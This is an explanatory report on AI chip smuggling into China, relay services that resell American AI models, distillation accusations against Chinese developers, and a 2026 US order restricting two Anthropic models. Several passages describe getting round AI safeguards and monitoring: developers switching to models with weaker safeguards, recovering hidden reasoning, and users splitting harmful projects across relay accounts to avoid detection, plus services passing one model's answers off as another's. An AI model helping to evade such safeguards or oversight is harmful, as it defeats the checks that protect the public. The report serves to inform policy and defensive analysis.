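The diversion estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI's median estimate of this share is about 25 per cent. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a note puts the upper limit at 60 per cent.

This simplified version of Epoch AI's calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Super Micro case reached China, and three-quarters of them would be 106,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and half of them would be about 55,000. The other ten cases add 30,000, bringing the sum to 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the figure to 153,000. Dividing this by the detection rate gives the estimate for all smuggled chips.

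| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 191,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |

Every row uses the same evidence, but the highest total is eight times the lowest. Excluding Megaspeed would lower each total by only 29 per cent.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its median estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33 per cent. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier offences. If a smuggler sends 20 shipments, each with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the authorities have a 64 per cent chance of discovering at least one. They can then use messages, invoices and bank transfers to trace the others, and so may learn of all 20 shipments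 after stopping only one.

This also means a large smuggler runs a much higher risk over several years than on any one delivery. But investigations are slow, so the cases known by April 2026 may have missed much of the smuggling in 2025.

### How the estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year and 6 per cent of its capacity for running finished models. CNAS also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these figures unreliable.

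Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI set the medians side by side.

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

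Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips smuggled into China rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled. Computing power rose faster in these estimates because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled more of the newest models in 2025.

Each median lies well within the other estimates' ranges, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about Chinese sellers largely from CNAS.

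### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send American-made servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment does not name, ordered the servers as if for its own use, then had them repackaged and sent to China. When inspectors came to see the servers, the alleged conspirators showed them non-working replicas.

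According to the Justice Department, the Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe that whole amount as smuggled. The department gives a specific figure for diversion to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million of servers went there. Epoch AI assumes a higher total because the indictment also says that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If prosecutors could prove only the $510 million, the case would account for about 29,000 H100-equivalents instead of 106,000.

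Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove the case against Liaw or show how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

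Other people's arrests apparently did little to deter the group. In messages from the indictment described by Fortune (2026), an executive sent Liaw an article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and said he was worried. Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, and he allegedly replied with a row of crying faces and carried on.

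In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents that hid illegal exports to China. They include a senior Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

### Megaspeed and Operation Gatekeeper

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business, rapidly became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI bases its figure on the gap of 50,000, but the gap does not show where the missing equipment went. Some of it could have been in storage or in transit.

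On 8 December 2026 prosecutors expanded the Super Micro case to include Megaspeed's orders. They charged Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, with financing servers for Megaspeed and coordinating their shipment to China (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). The alleged recipients include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. US law enforcement had apparently not officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling before (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

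Prosecutors say Super Micro's compliance staff stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw allegedly tried to get around them by having a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that June. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated as chief executive, told senators in early December 2026 that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened several customers down the supply chain.

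The new charges complicate Epoch AI's count. In April, Epoch treated Megaspeed and Super Micro as separate cases, partly because reports suggested that Megaspeed bought from other suppliers. If Super Micro servers also went to Megaspeed, Epoch may have counted some chips twice or missed orders placed through front companies.

In Operation Gatekeeper, a smaller case in which a court has already accepted guilty pleas, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million of the funding came from China. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips believed, based on the plea agreement, to have reached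 China.

| Defendant | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Super Micro | Pleaded guilty, sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Super Micro | Fugitive |
| Shuwei Shao | Super Micro, over Megaspeed's orders | Fugitive |
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | Gatekeeper | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong | Gatekeeper | Charged in late 2025 |

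Prosecutors have kept bringing new cases. In January 2026, a Chinese national living in California pleaded guilty to conspiring to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars (Clough, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, 2026). Around the start of October, prosecutors charged another California resident with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

### Did the H20 ban increase smuggling?

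The US ban on Nvidia's H20 from April to July 2025 is a possible test of whether tighter rules increase smuggling. The ban cut off a popular chip that Chinese companies had bought legally, and the cost model predicts that some of those companies would turn to smugglers.

The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those months. Epoch AI estimates that this equals about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of the total. The $510 million of Super Micro servers allegedly reached China in the same period, so the Financial Times total may include some of them.

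Reported smuggling during the ban was about as large, in raw computing power, as the legal supply of H20s it might have replaced. By Epoch AI's figures, China had imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban. If those arrived evenly over 15 months, that was 44,000 a quarter. However, the ban did not necessarily cause all of the smuggling.

The B200 had only recently become available, and Chinese buyers wanted it more than any other chip. Smuggling would probably have grown in those months even if Nvidia had kept selling the H20, which was much weaker and suited to different work. Fortune reports that in messages cited in the Super Micro indictment, Liaw promised to ship 512 B200s by February, before the H20 ban, and urged speed "before May 13". He may have been trying to beat the January 2025 rule on model weights, which would also have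 limited chip exports to most countries from mid-May. If so, the prospect of a restriction made smugglers hurry, just as it made lawful buyers stockpile.

Epoch AI estimates that more chips were smuggled during the H20 ban, but partly because it assumes that large sellers could handle more chips in those months than at other times. Its model therefore cannot settle whether the ban increased smuggling. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted the ban in July. But the Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Epoch AI does not know whether smuggling rose again.

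CNAS judged chip smuggling into China to be fairly small in late 2023, and it grew much larger in 2024, after the October 2023 rule cut off buyers' access to the A800 and H800. This gives some further support to the idea that tighter controls lead to more smuggling, but demand for AI chips also rose sharply in 2024, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rule. A convincing test would need monthly prices or quantities for the same smuggled chip before, during and after a ban, and nobody has published such data.

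### Routes that C4ADS traced in 2026

Court cases describe smuggling routes that the authorities have found and often closed. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that traces illicit trade through public records, looked for others and published its findings in September. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were usually a small part of a contract with a reseller that had no established right to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Finally, it found that Megaspeed has a complicated ownership structure that may have ties to China.

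The university records are weaker evidence of smuggling than the shipments are. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists, among others, a state institute that bought four A100s and a Shanghai university that sought two A800s. Nvidia had sold both chips lawfully in China before the rules tightened, so a reseller in 2025 might have been selling old stock.

C4ADS counted chips and shipments worth about $15 million, or 3 per cent of what prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of the Super Micro scheme. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the records. Its evidence is more useful for showing how many institutions and countries are involved than for estimating the volume.

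Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, found a similar pattern in more than 3,800 purchase records from the Chinese military and government. In many notices, buyers named Nvidia chips and posted the requests on the military's official procurement sites, so they evidently did not fear being seen. Costello concludes that the controls caused delays and shortages but did not end the military's access. A laboratory can get four chips from a local reseller, but a developer that wants tens of thousands needs suppliers on the scale of those in the Super Micro case, and orders that large are more likely to attract investigators.

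## Regional bans on AI models, relay services and distillation

A Chinese developer who is short of chips can still use an American model, which runs in someone else's data centre and sends back only its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies refuse customers in China, but a large trade has grown up in reselling their models there, often below the official price. According to Anthropic and the US government, Chinese AI companies have also used this trade to collect millions of answers and train their own models on them.

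### Company policy and law

OpenAI has never offered its models in mainland China, but at first it did little to stop developers there from using its API. In June 2024 it warned them that it would block traffic from China and other unsupported countries from 9 July. Chinese rivals, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, quickly offered free credits to developers who switched to their models.

According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the strictest controls. Customers need a phone number, a foreign bank card and a matching billing address. Chinese companies could still keep their access through subsidiaries abroad until 5 September 2025, when Anthropic began refusing any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another unsupported region.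 In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie because of how they were using Claude or because their accounts looked suspicious.

| Measure | Who imposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Block on API traffic from China, July 2024 | OpenAI | Company policy |
| Ban on companies under majority Chinese ownership, September 2025 | Anthropic | Company policy |
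| Identity checks for selected users, April 2026 | Anthropic | Company policy |
| Order restricting two Anthropic models, June 2026 | US government | Law |
| Registration and security assessment of AI services | Chinese government | Law |

People often confuse the companies' rules with the government's. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) attributes the ban on Chinese users to the US government. But *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes it as the companies' own, and Anthropic says it decided on its ban for national security reasons. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US export controls did not cover the large-scale copying of a model through its answers either.

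Someone who breaks a company's terms of service usually loses an account, whereas someone who breaks export controls can go to prison. In the cost model, *L* is therefore very small for an ordinary customer. It can be much larger for a seller who opens accounts with stolen bank cards, which is fraud whatever the company's policy on China.

Chinese law also forbids much of the trade. Anyone offering an AI service there has to register it and pass a security assessment, which resellers of American models generally don't do. Qian found that small operators mostly escaped punishment but that the risk grew with the size of the business, and that the government was not especially keen to cut its developers off from American models. Chinese authorities acted against relay operators in August 2026, but the trade was still open that autumn. 안 (2026), in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* ("China's token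 grey market"), recounts a report in The Information that six of about thirty tenants in one Beijing office building were selling access to American models.

### How relay services work

A relay service, called a transfer station in China, passes customers' requests to an AI model under its own accounts. The customer's software contacts the relay's server, which forwards the request to the American company from outside China and returns the answer, so the customer doesn't need a VPN. Customers don't need a foreign bank card either, because they pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. A programmer can start using a relay by changing one setting, whereas PGP was hard enough to use that it put off many potential users in the 1990s.

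Qian based her account on informal conversations, public discussions and desk research. She found that almost nobody ran the whole business.

| Role | What they do |
|---|---|
| Account suppliers | Register accounts in bulk or buy them from others |
| Supporting suppliers | Sell the phone numbers, payment cards and internet connections that the accounts need |
| Relay operators | Forward requests, collect payment and replace accounts that the AI company closes |
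| Resellers | Buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals, for example on the shopping site Taobao |
| Customers | Programmers, companies, app makers, academics, students and hobbyists |

This division of labour fits the cost model's prediction that specialists will spread the fixed cost of evasion over many customers. It also makes the trade hard to shut down. When an AI company closes a relay's accounts, suppliers have more to sell and customers still want to buy, so a replacement can be running within hours.

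### Why relays are cheaper than the official service

AI companies charge API customers by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. According to Qian, relays usually charge about 15 per cent of the official price, or one yuan for every dollar of usage. Some charge 10 per cent or even 5. By contrast, smuggled Nvidia chips sell for well above the manufacturer's price.

Some of the discount comes from exploiting the companies' prices. Relays use the free credit given to new accounts, buy other people's unused allowances and use discounts meant for universities and businesses. They also share flat-rate subscriptions. Suppose a $200 monthly subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 through the API (the second figure is invented). A relay that sold all of it at 15 per cent of the API price would take in $300 and make $100 profit. Other accounts cost the relay almost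 nothing because they were paid for with stolen cards. Nobody knows what share of the trade such accounts make up.

Relays can also cut costs by supplying a cheaper model than the customer ordered, or earn extra by selling records of what customers ask. Several Chinese developers told Qian that reselling access mainly served to attract customers and that the records were the real source of profit.

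Relays charge a fraction of the official price, so some customers would use them even if Anthropic sold its models in China. The size of the relay market is therefore a poor measure of how many people use relays because of the bans. But the trade seems to be concentrated in China, a view that Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reached after reading an investigation of the market. The regional bans therefore probably account for much of the demand.

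### Counting the relays

Team Cymru, a company that sells data on internet threats, scanned the internet for relays in 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the company confirmed 10,867 in eight days and later counted more than 80,000. Nearly all of the first group ran one of two free programs by the same developer. The servers were spread over 457 hosting networks, none with more than about 11 per cent of them, so no single hosting company could shut down much of the trade.

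These figures count servers, not businesses or customers. Some developers run a relay only for themselves, partly to avoid exposing their data to a stranger, while one commercial relay may serve thousands of people. The rise from 10,867 to more than 80,000 may also reflect a longer search rather than rapid growth.

The researchers also looked at traffic through a cluster of 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them, sending about 14 terabytes in eight days. Seventeen relays sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received only 1.4 gigabytes back. Team Cymru thinks automated, large-scale querying could explain this imbalance, but it could not read the requests, so it could not tell what the users were doing. Ordinary programming would produce a similar imbalance, because coding tools send the model long files and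 the earlier conversation with each new question.

Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 per cent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, which are tied to the value of an ordinary currency. It also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models. The rise is consistent with customers being eager to try the models, though Chainalysis says it can't establish the cause from its data.

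Both companies sell products to people who worry about this activity, so they have an interest in making it look large and dangerous, but their basic counts are still the best available. Chainalysis's method is also limited, because 60 per cent of the services it surveyed took no cryptocurrency. Most payments probably go through WeChat and Alipay, where the Chinese government could stop them far more easily than the American government could.

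### Did customers get the model they paid for?

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of what these services supply. The researchers started with the code published alongside papers from two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used a commercial model, 21 reached it through an unofficial service. By searching for other code that used the same addresses, the researchers found 17 such services in 187 research papers. Individuals who gave no clear information about their identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

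The researchers then tested three popular services in detail. They ordered eight models from each and tried to identify what they had received by its "fingerprint", which meant asking a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In a trial on models they had already identified, the method was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest supplier in 3 per cent of cases.

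Eleven of the 24 combinations, or 46 per cent, failed the test. When asked for GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, two of the services returned answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. In seven of the failures, the answers matched a cheaper, older or less capable model. In the other four, they matched a newer or larger one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model, so those four may be due to careless configuration or errors in the test. The services also seem to have replaced DeepSeek's models, even though these are cheap and legal in China.

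In the best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the three services. Qian cites these figures as evidence of model swapping. However, the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, so the cause may be something else, such as different settings. Zhang and colleagues say that poor performance alone can't show which model a service is running.

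The audit covered three of 17 services and did not include Claude, the model that many relay customers most want, so its percentages don't apply to the market as a whole. They do show that customers can't assume a model is labelled accurately, and that some published research may describe a different model from the one it names. This uncertainty also reduces what a Chinese user gains from getting round a ban. A programmer may be able to tell after a difficult task that the model is worse than it should be, but has no simple way to prove it.

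### What relays do with customers' requests

Every request passes through the relay's server in readable form, so the operator can keep a full record. A programmer's record may include a company's source code and passwords. A record of a long programming task is also valuable to an AI developer, because it shows the problem, the model's attempts to solve it and often whether the user accepted the result.

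In May 2026 Qian could not confirm that relays were systematically selling these records, although Chinese developers said that some did. Collections of Claude's answers with no clear origin were already available on a public website. Some developers also warned that operators could use private information for fraud or blackmail. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) said that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought conversations recorded by middlemen and trained models partly on them. It also accused another company, MiniMax, of setting up its own relay through a shell company. The relay sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect the conversations.

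People who had never used a relay could lose their privacy too. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. Some relays made the opposite substitution, giving a Chinese model to customers who had paid for an American one.

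The trade also uses the identities of people who take no part in it. The photograph and identity document that someone supplies to open an AI account can later help a criminal open a fraudulent bank account in that person's name. Qian points out that many of these people live in poor countries and would have to deal with the legal consequences themselves.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models without permission, which their terms of service prohibit. The process has four main steps.

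1. The developer gathers tasks that the student should learn to do, such as fixing faults in a program. It can write them, generate them automatically or take them from real users.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It removes wrong or badly written answers, sometimes using the teacher to grade them.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

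In the last step, the student takes a task and the beginning of the teacher's answer as input, then assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigns probability *P* to the teacher's next token, its error is −log *P*. A probability of 10 per cent means an error of about 2.3, and 50 per cent means about 0.7. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total error over all the answers, so the student becomes more likely to respond as the teacher would.

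A developer distilling its own model can see the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible token, not only the ones it chose. An outsider generally gets only the finished text, so the student model learns less from each answer. The teacher's reasoning makes up for some of this because it shows how to reach the answer, so outside developers try to collect it and companies try to hide it.

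A teacher model can also score a student model's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The student learns from these scores and doesn't have to copy the teacher's wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek used Claude this way.

### The accusations

In its first detailed figures, published in February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In a September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave much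 higher totals.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
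| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That averages about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. Such use is plainly automated, but automation alone doesn't prove distillation, since programming tools also send hundreds of requests and a relay combines many customers in one account.

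Anthropic says it linked the accounts to particular companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. This is stronger evidence than the volume of traffic, but Anthropic has not released the data, so outsiders can't check it. Sorting the traffic must also be difficult. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in a pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, and one relay network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

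The US government has made similar accusations. In April 2026 the White House issued a memo alleging "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese entities through tens of thousands of accounts. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the agencies traced the activity to at least late 2024 and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also said Chinese companies had saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

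Qian thinks Anthropic's February account and the White House memo were wrong to treat the relays as something a few laboratories had built to copy American models. She describes a much larger public market that those laboratories also use. Anthropic's September report comes closer to her view, since it describes companies buying conversations from independent resellers.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both called the accusations groundless, but their replies differed somewhat. The foreign ministry said that China's progress in AI came from its own efforts. The commerce ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral method that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation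 as a reason to act against Chinese companies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) argues that the White House wants to spread American AI abroad only on terms that suit American interests.

The charge of a double standard has some merit, because Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models (Fortune, 2026). But the commerce ministry defends only distillation as a technique and does not address fake accounts or stolen cards.

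### How much does distillation explain?

Anthropic says that these Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they have taken from American models. The Chinese foreign ministry, quoted by Chan, instead credits the country's "technological self-reliance and strength". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

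A rough calculation shows that the answers can make up only a small part of a large model's training data. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February contained an assumed 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many. Most of the exchanges were MiniMax's, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to only 300 million tokens.

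However, the number of answers collected is a poor guide to how much they helped. A model gets most of its general knowledge from the trillions of tokens in the first stage of training, and developers then use a much smaller set of good examples to teach it to reason, write programs and use tools. Anthropic says the Chinese companies were after those skills. It also says its own experiments produced significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected, though it has published no figures. It is therefore plausible that distillation helped a great deal with particular skills, but Anthropic's account doesn't show how much any Chinese model gained. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the Chinese companies could do.

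Anthropic has several reasons to stress the importance of distillation. The Chinese companies are its competitors, it has asked the US government for help against them, and it supports the chip controls that their success seems to call into question. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

That argument is weak for the simplest form of distillation. The American company's chips generate the teacher's answers, and training on them takes little computing power. At the rate of V3's original training run, training on 32 billion tokens would take about 6,000 chip-hours, or $12,000 at $2 an hour. The argument is stronger for training in which the student makes many attempts at each task, because the student's developer has to supply the computing power for those attempts. The developer also needs a capable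 model to start with. Distillation can therefore offset some of the effect of the chip controls, but not a lack of chips in the first stage of training.

### What the AI companies have done about it

Anthropic first tried to recognise distillation by patterns such as thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill from coordinated accounts. It now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and close them all at once, because relays quickly replace accounts closed one at a time. It also exchanges information with other AI companies. When an account seems to belong to a reseller or to someone in an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and close the account if it gets none.

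A second kind of defence makes the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic says that companies have repeatedly found ways to recover the full text, and that it is still strengthening its protection. The summaries also prevent legitimate customers from reading exactly how the model reached an answer.

Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's safeguards seem to have spoiled the results. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. So one company's precautions may only send a determined customer to a competitor or to one of the company's own older products.

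Restricting a model to selected customers has apparently been more effective. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. But a restricted model earns less money and helps fewer people. Relays exist because companies want to sell to almost everyone outside a few countries.

### What the companies can see through a relay

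A relay hides the customer's identity and location from the AI company but not the content of the request, so the company can still study what people are asking for. If one organisation sends enough requests, the company may be able to identify it. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Such requests show what a rival lacks and what it plans to make next, as did the shopping lists that the West obtained from Soviet collectors.

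Anthropic also learned things that the users would have wanted to keep from an American company. It says that Moonshot forwarded surveillance footage of one person, apparently from a user connected to the Chinese military, and that requests forwarded by DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic would not have seen any of this if the regional ban had been completely effective.

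Relays leave AI companies knowing much less about individual users. Qian warns that someone trying to make a biological weapon could hide behind a relay just as a student doing homework could. The AI company might recognise a dangerous request and refuse it, but it could not tell the police who had sent it. Closing the account would also cut off the relay's other customers for a while, and the dangerous user could be back within hours. A careful user could also split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and send them through different accounts, making the pattern much harder to notice.

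Relays also distort AI companies' data on where their customers are. In April 2026, Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world. Qian suggests that many of those users were really in China, although Singapore also has a large technology industry. A relay operator knows more about its customers than the AI company does, because it sees both their requests and their payment details. If Anthropic is right about MiniMax's shell company, the Chinese developer has been able to see how its potential customers use the American models it competes with.

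## The June 2026 US order on two Anthropic models

Anthropic had chosen to ban Chinese customers and could decide how closely to check who its customers were. In June 2026 the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, including people in allied countries and its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, for nearly three weeks.

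### From release to return

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic disables both models within hours |
| 26 June | The department allows Mythos 5 for listed US organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff |
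| 30 June | The department ends the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix security flaws.

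Anthropic's existing checks, such as a phone number and a matching billing address, show roughly where a customer is but not the customer's citizenship. A French engineer working in California could pass all of them. Switching the models off for everyone also left relay services with no accounts to resell, so users could only wait or use something else. Anthropic's older models and competitors' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed available.

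On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Mythos 5 came back at first only for the American organisations the government had approved four days earlier. Anthropic was still talking to officials about its other partners, including foreign ones, so the government still had some say over who could use the model after the order ended.

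### A licence for using a model

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation normally involves, and that it had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. Oddly, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the department relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the requirement to foreign nationals from every country.

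The United States had never enforced export controls on the use of an AI model. Export control law fits a model's weights well, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's computers, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. A model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyberweapon. But the department restricted the models as a whole rather than particular kinds of answers.

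For the order to cover ordinary users, the government had to treat asking a model a question and getting a reply as an export. Officials had not traditionally treated the use of online software this way. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to foreign remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

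Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a question legally "releases" a model, because the user never sees its weights or source code. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers, as Anthropic has often complained. But the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis at least plausible, but he too thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

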